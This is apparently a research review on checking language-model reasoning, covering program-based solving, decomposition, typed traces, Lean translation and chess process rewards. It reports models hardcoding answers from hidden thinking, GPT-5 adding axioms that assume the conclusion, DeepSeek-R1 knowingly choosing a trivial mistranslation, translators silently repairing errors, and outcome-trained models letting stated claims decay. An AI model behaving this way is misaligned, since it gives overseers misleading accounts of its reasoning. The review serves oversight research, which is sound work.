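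The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning trips to meet several friends, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. Even so, in 85% of the 2,000 traces the models tried out or ruled out possible values for the answer, which used 24% of all thinking tokens. When they did this, they usually reached a complete answer before writing the program.

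One of the paper's examples shows how such an answer can get into a program. Ann, Bob and Cy need seats in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Suppose the model decides while thinking that Ann takes chair 1, Bob chair 2 and Cy chair 3. It could then write a program that

- prints that arrangement without computing anything (hardcoded)
- fixes Ann in chair 1 and searches for the other two (partly fixed)
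- searches all the arrangements, but in an order that finds this one first (steered)
- searches under the stated constraints alone (independent).

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 used something from the model's thinking text: 47 were hardcoded, 88 were partly fixed and 28 were steered. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the hardcoded programs, all for the trip-planning task in Python. So most programs did a real search, and the solving in the thinking text was redundant.

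The exceptions matter for oversight because testing the output can't detect them. When the answer in the thinking was correct, all 26 hardcoded programs passed. When it was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs was right, compared with 32% of the 84 independent ones. Still, 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread the problem and used that reading in both.

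A program that hardcodes its answer is an extreme case that still meets Lyu and colleagues' guarantee. For Maya's problem, that program would be `print(43)`, which an interpreter runs faithfully even though it contains none of the reasoning. An overseer could easily spot that line, but a partly hardcoded search is harder to recognise.

Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the share of solving in the traces by only about a quarter. The warnings almost eliminated GPT-OSS's hardcoded trip plans, but some programs still followed an order of friends that the model had chosen while thinking.

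Hiding the numbers worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced each value with a placeholder, such as T1 for a time, and gave the real values to the program only when it ran. In Maya's problem, the model would get letters in place of the numbers and have to write `n * p - g`. Tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. A model can't hardcode an answer that depends on values it wasn't given. An overseer can also run such a program on new values with known answers to check it.

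They tested placeholders with two models on the two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem. One of them, Qwen, thought for 54% longer, partly to make its programs handle values it couldn't see. Another language model classified the traces and programs, and it agreed with a human on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

### Splitting a question between separate contexts

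*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) tested task decomposition on an Anthropic model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The model tested was not a reasoning model, and all its reasoning was in the visible output.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model could reason in ordinary prose, or it could write labelled subquestions and answer them in the same context. In the third method, factored decomposition, a separate instance answered each subquestion. The instance asked when The Shins formed received only that subquestion, and a final call combined the two dates, 1996 and 2004, into an answer.

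The researchers tested faithfulness in several ways on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a step, let the model rewrite the steps after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The traces the researchers inspected never mentioned the suggestion, so a drop in accuracy meant something outside the stated reasoning had affected the answer.

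| Measure | Prose | Labelled subquestions, one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Points lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column shows the effect of the format alone. Labelled subquestions barely reduced accuracy and made the answer depend more on the written steps, but they also made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced that susceptibility, because most of the instances never received the suggestion. Some susceptibility remained because the calls that split the question and combined the answers still received the original question.

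The mistake test is harder to interpret. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, and the test counts this as ignoring the reasoning. Prose may give a model more opportunity to correct itself. When the researchers instead cut the reasoning short, labelled subquestions answered in one context looked hardly more faithful than prose, while subquestions answered in separate contexts again looked the most faithful.

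Factored decomposition lost much of the accuracy that prose reasoning gained. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Prose reasoning added 6.3 points to that score, while factored decomposition added only 2.1. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training might reduce this loss of accuracy. Schulz cites a later result by Sandoval and colleagues in which decomposition helped a trusted model monitor an untrusted one.

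### Type rules for school arithmetic

Software can check whether each written step is well formed, instead of computing the answer from a program. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) bases such a check on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a program of that type. For instance, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns evidence for P into evidence for Q. Perrier proposes that a faithful trace should similarly be a program whose types fit together from the premises to the conclusion.

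GPT-5 had to write its solution as a JSON object with premises, operations and an answer. The format applied to the visible output and did not cover GPT-5's hidden thinking. Each operation has a type rule, such as

Compute-Add: number × number → number

Therefore: number → answer.

Values also have units. Addition requires two values with the same unit, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is not allowed.

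A program then builds a graph with one kind of node for values and another for operations. Arrows lead from each operation's inputs to the operation, and from the operation to its result. One GSM8K problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 scattered fruit. In its graph, 6 and 20 lead to a multiplication that gives 120. The 120 and the 67 lead to an addition that gives 187, which leads to the conclusion.

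The acceptance test uses three main measures: the share of steps that meet the preconditions of their rules (E), the share of arithmetic operations with consistent units (U), and whether a typed path connects the premises to the conclusion. There are two versions of the test, which Perrier calls gates:

- relaxed: E ≥ 0.30 and a path exists
- strict: E ≥ 0.80, U ≥ 0.80, a path exists and the numbers are consistent.

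GPT-5 writes several programs for each problem. The system discards those that fail the gate and returns the most common answer among the rest. If none pass, it gives no answer.

The next table shows the gates applied to three programs. The first and third are Perrier's examples, and the second is an invented misreading of the raspberry problem. In the third, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The model labelled the 60 as a plain count instead of dollars.

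| | Raspberries | Raspberries, misread | Joseph's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 6 × 20 = 120 | 6 + 20 = 26 | 500 − 60 = 440 |
| Second step | 120 + 67 = 187 | 26 + 67 = 93 | 500 + 440 = 940 |
| E | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| U | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Path exists | yes | yes | yes |
| Relaxed gate | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Strict gate | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Answer | right | wrong | right |

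The strict gate accepts the wrong answer because clusters and fruit are both counts, so the types allow the model to add them. It rejects the right answer because a unit is mislabelled. Perrier defends the rejection by arguing that subtracting a count from dollars is not a sound step, and a mislabelled unit can point to confusion. But the numbers and operations in Joseph's case were all correct. Under the paper's rules, the graph should also have left out the badly typed step. That would have broken the path, and the relaxed gate would have rejected the program too.

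### Where the 50 points come from

Perrier reports that on 199 GSM8K problems, a baseline that gave only answers scored 19.6%, the relaxed gate 69.8% and the strict gate 54.3%. Perrier attributes the relaxed gate's gain of about 50 points over the baseline to filtering by type.

The baseline wrote no reasoning, however, so the comparison combines the effect of writing steps with the effect of checking them. A separate table counts individual runs. The relaxed gate accepted 586, of which 511 were right, and rejected 614, of which 251 were right. Before any filtering, accuracy was therefore

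(511 + 251) / (586 + 614) = 762 / 1,200 = 63.5%.

If these are the same experiments, about 44 of the 50 points were present before the gate filtered anything, so most of the gain would come from writing out the steps. The remaining 6 points only roughly estimate the effect of filtering, because 63.5% is an average over runs and 69.8% comes from a vote on each problem.

They may not be the same experiments. The paper reports three samples per problem, which would make 597 runs instead of 1,200. It also reports that 140 problems had at least one accepted run, but three samples each would give at most 420 accepted runs, not 586. Six samples for each of 200 problems would fit the totals.

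Another figure in the paper appears to support filtering by type. Perrier reports that a vote over all the runs, with no gate, scored only 35.7%. But this is incompatible with 63.5% of runs being right if there were three per problem. If the vote on a problem is wrong, at most one of its three runs can be right, so the highest possible accuracy over runs would be

0.357 × 1 + 0.643 × 1/3 = 57.1%.

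The scores are also very low for GPT-5, given that the older GPT-4o scored about 95% on GSM8K in every format that Yuan and colleagues tested. Perrier notes that GPT-5's outputs were often cut off and needed retries with a higher token limit, which may have lowered the scores. Perrier lists ordinary step-by-step reasoning among the planned baselines but gives no result for it, so the paper doesn't show whether typed steps are better than prose.

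The gate seems to separate good runs from bad ones. Accepted runs were right 87.2% of the time under the relaxed gate and 91.6% under the strict one, while rejected runs were right only 41% to 42% of the time. Problems with no accepted run apparently counted as wrong, so the relaxed gate's 69.8% accuracy on the 199 problems means its vote was right on 139 of the 140 it answered. The strict gate's vote was right on 108 of 112, so its extra tests mainly led the system to answer fewer problems.

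This could help an overseer decide which answers to trust. But a run that is cut off would probably fail the gate and also lack a correct answer, so the gate may partly be detecting truncation. A much simpler check for truncation might work as well.

### What a well-typed program proves

The Curry–Howard correspondence also explains why the misread raspberry program passes. A program proves the proposition that its type expresses. The type of Perrier's final step specifies only that a number goes in and an answer comes out, and both 93 and 187 are numbers. A program could prove that the bush has 187 berries only if its type described the bush.

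Proof assistants such as Lean have types that can express a whole problem. Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the stated theorem from the stated axioms. But someone still has to translate the English problem into axioms, and Lean cannot check the translation. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit this gap. Both are reasoning models, and only their visible output had to be in the formal language.

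On 303 logic problems, the researchers found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the axioms and the proof together. It usually reported failure when it couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt told it which answer to prove. They then split the work into two stages and told the model not to change the axioms in the second. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, it had assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages exposes such changes automatically.

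DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem in the first stage. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Lean accepted the proof, and a language model checking the translation missed the error. DeepSeek-R1's free-form thinking contained the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". An overseer who saw only the Lean code would have had a valid proof and no sign that the model had knowingly chosen the convenient reading.

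*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) makes the limit precise. Changing a "greater than" to a "less than" can produce a different problem with the same solver verdict, so no test based only on the verdict can tell the two apart. A checker that also uses the original question avoids this limit, but it has to interpret English, as Kim and colleagues' checker did, and it can make mistakes.

Even a correct translation wouldn't show that a typed trace is faithful, since GPT-5 could have found 187 in its hidden thinking first. Perrier compared the typed programs with prose reasoning for the same problems and found that they matched fully in 43% of cases and partly in another 38%. But the program and the prose could both omit the same part of the model's reasoning. Perrier accepts that the experiments don't show that the traces drive the model's computation. Adding a wrong suggestion to the question,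 as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, would have tested this more directly.

### Reasoning that doesn't fit the form

Schulz's doubt about scale applies to all these methods. *FLARE* (2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?", which is hard to turn into a program because it depends on context and on what counts as tasting good. A model could still write a program that lists the plant parts and assigns each a true or false value, but most of the reasoning would be in choosing those values.

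Perrier estimates that even in school arithmetic, only 40% to 60% of correct answers had a complete typed derivation under the paper's rules, and suggests that the rest relied on unstated steps or common sense. A strict requirement for typed steps would reject many of those answers or push the model to invent steps to fill the gaps. Other researchers let the model reason in prose and then translate the finished trace, or they reward the model during training for steps that pass a check.

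## Free reasoning translated into checkable form afterwards

A developer can let the reasoning model write freely, then have a second model translate the finished trace into a formal language that software can check. This resembles delayed structure for answers, except that the second model rewrites the reasoning too. In principle, the checker gets typed steps without format constraints impairing the first model's reasoning. But the checker tests the translation rather than the original trace, so its verdict applies to the original only as far as the translation is accurate.

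### How VeryTrace checks a trace

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, built a system of this kind. It works through a problem in four stages:

1. The reasoning model solves the problem in words.
2. An extraction model reads the problem, without the solution, and lists the starting facts, the standing assumptions and the constraints. Some constraints apply at every step (a robot may never enter a blocked cell) and others only at the end.
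3. A translation model reads the problem, the list and the trace, and rewrites the trace as typed steps in JSON.
4. A verifier checks the steps. If one fails, the reasoning model receives an error report and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The extraction model doesn't see the trace, because it might otherwise leave out a constraint that the trace breaks. But the translation prompt has the model add any further assumptions it finds in the trace, so a false assumption can still get onto the list.

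There are four types of step, and a program can fully check only one of them.

| Step | Contents | Check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPUTE | an assignment and its result | a program recalculates it |
| ASSUME | a premise taken from the context | a model audits it |
| DEDUCE | premises, a named rule and a claim | a model audits it |
| CONCLUDE | the final answer | a model audits it, taking earlier claims as true |

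The program also confirms that each step has the required fields and cites only earlier steps, and it tests any constraint written as a formula. An audit model checks the constraints stated only in words. The trace must pass every check. The rules for DEDUCE steps include modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B) and transitivity, but also a catch-all called direct deduction.

The reasoning is already partly structured before the system translates it. The prompt specifies small numbered steps, each with its premises, its calculation and any changed variables. This format applies to the model's visible output, which the system then translates. One of the three models tested was a reasoning model, and its thinking text had no required format.

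### One wrong step

Suppose a model writes of Maya's pens: "Five packs of 12 make 62 pens. She gives away 17, so 45 are left." The extraction model has already recorded 5 packs, 12 pens per pack and 17 pens given away. In VeryTrace's notation, slightly shortened, the first sentence becomes:

```json
{
  "inference_type": "compute",
  "claim": "Maya buys 62 pens",
  "premises": ["fact_1"],
  "compute_expr": "bought = packs * pens_per_pack",
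  "updates": {"bought": 62}
}
```

The verifier multiplies 5 by 12, gets 60 and compares it with the 62 under "updates". The step fails, and the report gives the step number and both values. The subtraction passes because the verifier uses the values already stated in the trace, and 62 − 17 is 45. The report therefore shows the reasoning model that the error began at the multiplication.

A wrong operation is harder to catch. If the trace had multiplied correctly but then added the 17 pens, the translated step would read `left = bought + given_away` with a result of 77, which is correct arithmetic. No model audits a COMPUTE step that runs, and the audit of the conclusion assumes earlier claims are true. The error would be caught only if the extraction model had written a suitable constraint or the translation included a separate DEDUCE step about what giving pens away means.

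The worst case for an overseer is a translation model that corrects an error in the original reasoning, such as by writing 60 where the original has 62. Every check on that step would then pass, although the original sentence was wrong.

### What the scores measure

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, 300 BabyBench tasks, in which the model plans a robot's path across a grid, and CLUTRR, in which it infers family relationships from a story. They compared the system with ordinary step-by-step prompting and with two other methods that have a model check its own work. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions about its draft, and in Natural Program, it checks each deductive step against stated premises. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

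| Task | Model | Plain | Chain-of-Verification | Natural Program | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 53.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Planning | Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| Planning | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 40.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| Planning | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 60.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
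| CLUTRR | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 61.7 |
| CLUTRR | Qwen3-Next Instruct | 27.0 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| CLUTRR | Qwen3-Next Thinking | 36.0 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

The Llama results make the method look better than it is, because Qwen3-Next Thinking, a much stronger model, did all the extraction, translation and auditing and gave Llama the error reports. The rows for Qwen3-Next Thinking are a fairer test, since the same model does everything. They show a large gain on planning, but the lead over Chain-of-Verification is one problem out of 30 on AIME, and there is no lead on CLUTRR.

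Much of the gain on planning seems to come from having a model review explicit steps and then try again, rather than from the mechanical checks. When Zhong and colleagues replaced those checks with a model's judgment of the calculations and constraints, the planning score fell from about 90% to 87%, still far above the 60% for plain prompting. On AIME, the same change lowered the score from 90% to 83%, a difference of two problems.

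How much a program can check depends heavily on the subject. It handled 81% of the checks on COMPUTE steps for AIME but 3% for CLUTRR. Of the checks on constraints, it handled 11% for AIME, 1% for CLUTRR, and 36% to 43% for planning.

These scores measure final answers after repair. If no version passes within five rounds, the system still returns the model's latest answer. An overseer would care more about how often the verifier approves a faulty trace. Zhong and colleagues measured this on school maths problems from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which human experts have marked any errors. The verifier accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

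Repeated attempts could make false acceptance more common. If a model kept submitting faulty solutions and the verifier accepted each with an independent probability of 0.097, the chance that one got through in five rounds would be

1 − (1 − 0.097)⁵ ≈ 0.40.

Real attempts aren't independent, and a verifier that catches an error once will probably catch it again. But a loop that stops at the first approval still favours arguments that the verifier can't find an error in, whether or not they are right.

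Checking also takes a lot of compute. Each round needs a call for the context, another for the translation, an audit of every ASSUME and DEDUCE step, and a final audit of the conclusion. Longer traces need more checks, and Zhong and colleagues expect the compute required to become a problem for very long ones.

### Translations that repair the argument

A translator used for checking has to preserve mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful translation as one with the same logical meaning as the original. The formal statement must therefore be true if the original step is valid and false if it is invalid. If a translator turns an invalid step into a true statement, the proof checker will approve it and the overseer will miss the error.

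Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A translator could turn every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1, which would keep the verdicts right and discard the content. Apart from producing no usable output, Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways to fail:

- error induction, in which a valid step becomes a false statement
- silent correction, in which an invalid step becomes a true statement
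- semantic drift, in which the verdict survives but the meaning changes.

The benchmark detects error induction and silent correction without human translations to compare against. It starts from 12,784 steps in ProcessBench solutions that experts had marked as free of errors. These solutions are the visible output of ordinary models that produced no separate thinking text. GPT-5.2 made a false version of each step by changing a number, sign or bound. Three models used as judges rated an average of 97.8% of these edits as successful.

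A translator turns both versions into Lean statements, and an automated prover tries to prove each statement and its negation. If it disproves the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has hidden one. Let e and c be the shares of valid and invalid steps where these things happen, and f the share of all steps with no usable translation. Half the steps are valid, so the share of unfaithful translations is at least

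e/2 + c/2 + f.

This is a lower bound because the prover sometimes fails to settle a statement, and the test can't detect semantic drift. Kim and colleagues saw such drift when DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and their model judge missed it.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained to translate into Lean and four general-purpose models. Goedel was the best of the specialised models overall, with the fewest induced errors and failed translations, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction, especially on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on correct proofs teaches a translator to produce something provable, whatever the input.

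The overall score can obscure this problem. Suppose one translator has e = 4%, c = 30% and f = 5%, and another has e = 10%, c = 16% and f = 20%. The first has a bound of 22% and the second 33%, yet the first silently corrects almost twice as many errors. In a system meant to catch bad reasoning, silent correction should count for more than failed translation, because an overseer can see when a translation fails.

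All four general-purpose models silently corrected mistakes less often than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored better overall than Goedel on every dataset. They are much larger, and they were prompted not to correct mistakes and given examples of false statements translated as written. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the prompt.

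In the published examples, translators made false steps provable in several ways. StepFun changed the false equation 2 × 54 = 118 to 2 × 54 = 108. GPT-5.2 translated the false claim that a line segment was 12 units long into the theorem 12 = 12, which leaves out the geometry. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the false formula "change = amount paid + total cost" into a theorem that assumes the formula and then concludes it. Only StepFun corrected the mistake, but the checker would have approved all three translations.

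### Repairs made to satisfy the compiler

Translation systems often send the compiler's error messages back to the model until the code compiles, which can encourage the model to silently correct mistakes in the original reasoning. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a tool that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix and multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match, Lean couldn't compile the statement, so the model would restore the transpose, even though its prompt told it to preserve the student's mistakes. This feedback loop caused 12 of the unfaithful translations.

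Experts compared the translated steps with the students' originals and found the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). Incorrect steps were a tenth of the total but accounted for more than half of the translation errors. The rates may differ for model traces, since these were human proofs, but the imbalance is consistent with the problem Cornish and colleagues found in model-written steps.

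Even a 2% rate of translation errors matters in a long trace. If each step in a correct 20-step trace had an independent 2% chance of a translation error that made it fail the check, the whole trace would pass with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The checker would reject about a third of such traces because of translation errors. This is only an illustration, since some unfaithful translations pass the check.

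### Can anything check the translation?

Another model can compare the two versions, and strong models are good at judging whether they match overall. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 460 mathematical statements and their Lean translations, with the relevant textbook context. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, distinguished faithful translations from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, which would be enough to discard most bad translations.

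Repairing faulty translations is harder. GPT-6 Astra found every defect in 34.3% of them, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Some statements lacked context and could reasonably be read in two ways, only one of which matched the translation. The model recognised 28.2% of these cases as undecidable and usually picked a reading in the rest. Models often leave definitions and conventions unstated in their traces, so a judge could easily approve a translation that rests on a guess.

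*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes translating the formal statement back into English, formalising that English again, and using a formal tool to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Agreement is some evidence of a faithful translation, but this test could miss a silent correction. If the translator corrects a mistaken 118 to 108 at the outset, the English version and the second formal version will both contain 108, so the two formal versions will agree even though the original mistake is missing from both.

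Comparing the back-translation with the original text avoids this problem. LeanSide shows students an English version of each Lean statement, written by a model that hasn't seen their proof. Students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 rounds of revision they found their own mistakes by noticing that the system had changed something. They missed three unfaithful steps, usually because a green mark beside the step had led them to look elsewhere. An overseer with thousands of model traces would have to automate this comparison or compare only a sample.

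### Gaps and omissions

A translator can also supply reasoning that the trace lacks. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested seven systems on written maths proofs after changing one number or symbol or deleting the justification for a step. The systems mostly failed to preserve the edits, and often restored the original content. They argue that a faithful translation should leave a deleted justification as a visible gap, for example with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. If the translator derives the claim itself, the check shows that the claim is provable, but not that the written argument proved it.

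VeryTrace's typed steps make some gaps easier to see because each DEDUCE step must cite its premises. But the verifier can test only cited premises. If a model takes its answer from the teacher's remark in Maya's problem and then writes an ordinary solution, no step cites the remark. The trace therefore passes, even if the extraction model listed the remark among the facts.

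## Chess models trained to state checkable claims

An overseer doesn't need to translate a trace if the model writes it in a checkable form. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this for chess and rewarded them for claims that a program confirmed. They call the method verifiable process supervision. Their main experiments used reasoning models and required the checkable form in the thinking text before the answer, whereas most earlier experiments structured only the visible output.

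Chess suits this question because a program can check almost everything a player might say about a move. The rules settle whether a move captures a knight or gives check. For claims about what happens later, the researchers used Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human player. Stockfish predicts the best continuation and gives each position a score c in hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns the score into a chance of winning:

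win rate = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)).

An advantage of two pawns (c = 200) therefore means a win rate of about 68%. Unlike Maya's word problem, a chess position is already a formal statement, so it doesn't need to be translated from English.

### Claims in fixed positions

In the first of two training stages, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic traces built from a database of engine analyses. Each trace covered the engine's top three moves in set phrases. For each move, it listed any capture, check or mate, the likely continuation, the score in pawns and the win rate. The trace ended by naming the best move. Although the traces are written in English sentences, they are structured because a program can find every claim by matching text patterns.

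The second stage was reinforcement learning on 50,000 puzzles in which one move is clearly best. The model wrote eight responses to each position, and the training algorithm, GRPO, made the responses that scored above their group's average more likely. The reward for a response was

R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + … + w₇r₇).

R_form rewards the right format. R_acc is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, had found that this graded reward often works better than a right-or-wrong one. The last term is the process reward, which outcome-only training left out, and λ was 1. Each r is a score from 0 to 1 for one subtask: win rate, pawn score, continuation, capture, check, mate, and whether the final move is the one with the highest stated win rate.

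### One reward calculation

Suppose two responses choose the same rook move, which captures a knight. The numbers in this example are invented. No forced mate exists, so the mate subtask drops out, and the other six have equal weights.

| Claim | Correct value | First trace | Reward | Second trace | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 67.6% | 71.5% | 0.62 | 97.5% | 0 |
| Pawn score | +2.0 | +2.5 | 0.86 | +10.0 | 0 |
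| Continuation | four moves | first two right | 0.70 | missing | 0 |
| Capture | knight | knight | 1 | bishop | 0 |
| Check | no | no | 1 | no | 1 |
| Final move has highest stated win rate | yes | yes | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.86 | | 0.33 |

A stated win rate earns full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's, and the reward then falls in a straight line to zero at 10 points. The first trace is 3.9 points off, so it earns

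1 − (3.9 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1) = 0.62.

The pawn score works the same way, with a limit of 3 pawns. The four moves of the continuation are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. Credit stops at the first mistake, so a continuation that first goes wrong on the third move earns 0.7.

If the chess network estimates the chance of winning at 0.68, both responses get an accuracy reward of 0.68. Leaving out the format reward, the first response totals 0.68 + 0.86 = 1.54 and the second 0.68 + 0.33 = 1.01. Outcome-only training would give both 0.68, so it would not favor the accurate trace. A missing claim scores zero, so a model can't protect its reward by leaving out a required claim, whereas a model penalized by a monitor that reads for misconduct might protect its reward by leaving things out.

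In practice, the software gives more weight to subtasks on which the model scores poorly. It keeps a running average μ of the model's score on each subtask and sets the weight in proportion to e^((1 − μ)/T), with a minimum of 0.05. T controls how strongly the weights favour weak subtasks. With T = 1, a subtask averaging 0.05 gets about 2.5 times the weight of one averaging 0.95. During training, the weight on the check subtask fell from 0.14 to the minimum within 20 steps, while the weight on continuations rose to 0.24. Adaptive weights helped only modestly compared with fixed weights after fine-tuning on 10,000 positions, but after fine-tuning on a million they cut the win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 points.

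### Better moves and worse claims

The next table compares models after fine-tuning alone, after outcome-only training, and after training with the process reward. Accuracy is the share of test positions where the model found the best move from an average of 27 legal moves. Win-rate error is the average gap between the stated and correct win rates, so 0.310 means 31 percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions where the model chose the move it had given the highest win rate.

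| Model and training | Accuracy | Win-rate error | Consistency | Captures described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-8B, process reward | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.978 | 0.463 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | 0.541 | 0.732 | 0.312 | 0.120 |
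| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, process reward | 0.545 | 0.286 | 0.985 | 0.523 |

Outcome-only training more than doubled both models' accuracy while most of their stated reasoning got worse. Qwen3-8B described captures correctly only about half as often as before. But 0.3% of its outputs broke the required format, the same share as before training, so an overseer who checked only the format would have missed the decline.

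The process reward removed most of this damage without reducing accuracy. The model's win-rate claims were still off by 22 points on average, more than twice the 10-point error at which the reward falls to zero. The consistency score measures only whether the model followed its own estimates, so it can be nearly perfect even when those estimates are poor.

Some of the decline came from omitted claims. The researchers counted a missing win rate as an error of 100 points, or 1.0. After outcome-only training, the smaller Qwen3-4B had an error of 1.0 and a consistency of 0, meaning it had practically stopped stating win rates. Its accuracy was 0.546, and only 0.5% of its outputs counted as format errors. A schema with a required win-rate field would have caught these omissions, but not factual errors such as describing a knight as a bishop.

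The size of the decline also depends on when training stops. Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's win-rate error passed 0.90 by step 200 of outcome-only training, so the 0.452 in the table must come from another point in the run. Smaller models deteriorated sooner, the 4-billion-parameter model by step 100 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model by step 80. Qwen3-8B did improve on one kind of claim. It recognised checks correctly 94% of the time after outcome-only training, up from 65%.

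The decline probably happens because the outcome reward does not directly depend on the accuracy of the model's claims. If a stated win rate doesn't help the model choose a move, it can become inaccurate or disappear without lowering the reward. In one example, a model trained this way chose a move that gave check and claimed a forced mate in ten with a win rate above 99.99%, though no such mate existed. It then described the alternatives in almost the same words.

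### Training without the structured start

The researchers also trained models with outcome rewards only, without first teaching them the set phrases. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 0.507 with this training and 0.536 with the structured format and process rewards. Qwen3-4B's was 0.526 and 0.544. The structured models were slightly more accurate, but the fine-tuning that taught them the phrases also gave them 10,000 positions of expert analysis, which could account for the difference. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never learned to produce a usable answer without that fine-tuning.

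The free-form traces had no fixed places for claims, so the pattern-matching checker couldn't score them. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rate both kinds of trace from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Qwen3-8B was almost equally accurate with either format, but its structured traces averaged 3.42 and its free-form ones 2.58. The clarity instructions favoured the structured traces by giving credit for named moves, numerical evaluations and win rates, which the set phrases contain. None of the four ratings measured whether the numbers in the traces were right.

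This difference in measurement is a strong argument for structure. Set phrases let the researchers see each kind of claim become less accurate and then reward the model for getting it right, whereas they had to rely on ratings of overall quality for free-form traces.

Using GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the process reward worked less well. The model learned an informal style of thinking out loud, and GPT-4o gave its traces 2.25 overall, compared with 3.42 for the checker-trained model. Rating traces with GPT-4o-mini also made training about 25% slower. The checker slowed it by only about 3%, from 610 to 630 seconds per step, because the researchers had run Stockfish on all the positions beforehand.

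### The same pattern in school arithmetic

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model. One process reward checked whether each written calculation was correct, and another checked whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
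| Fine-tuned | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Outcome-only, no structured start | 76.0 | 68.1 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned, then outcome-only | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Fine-tuned, then process reward | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

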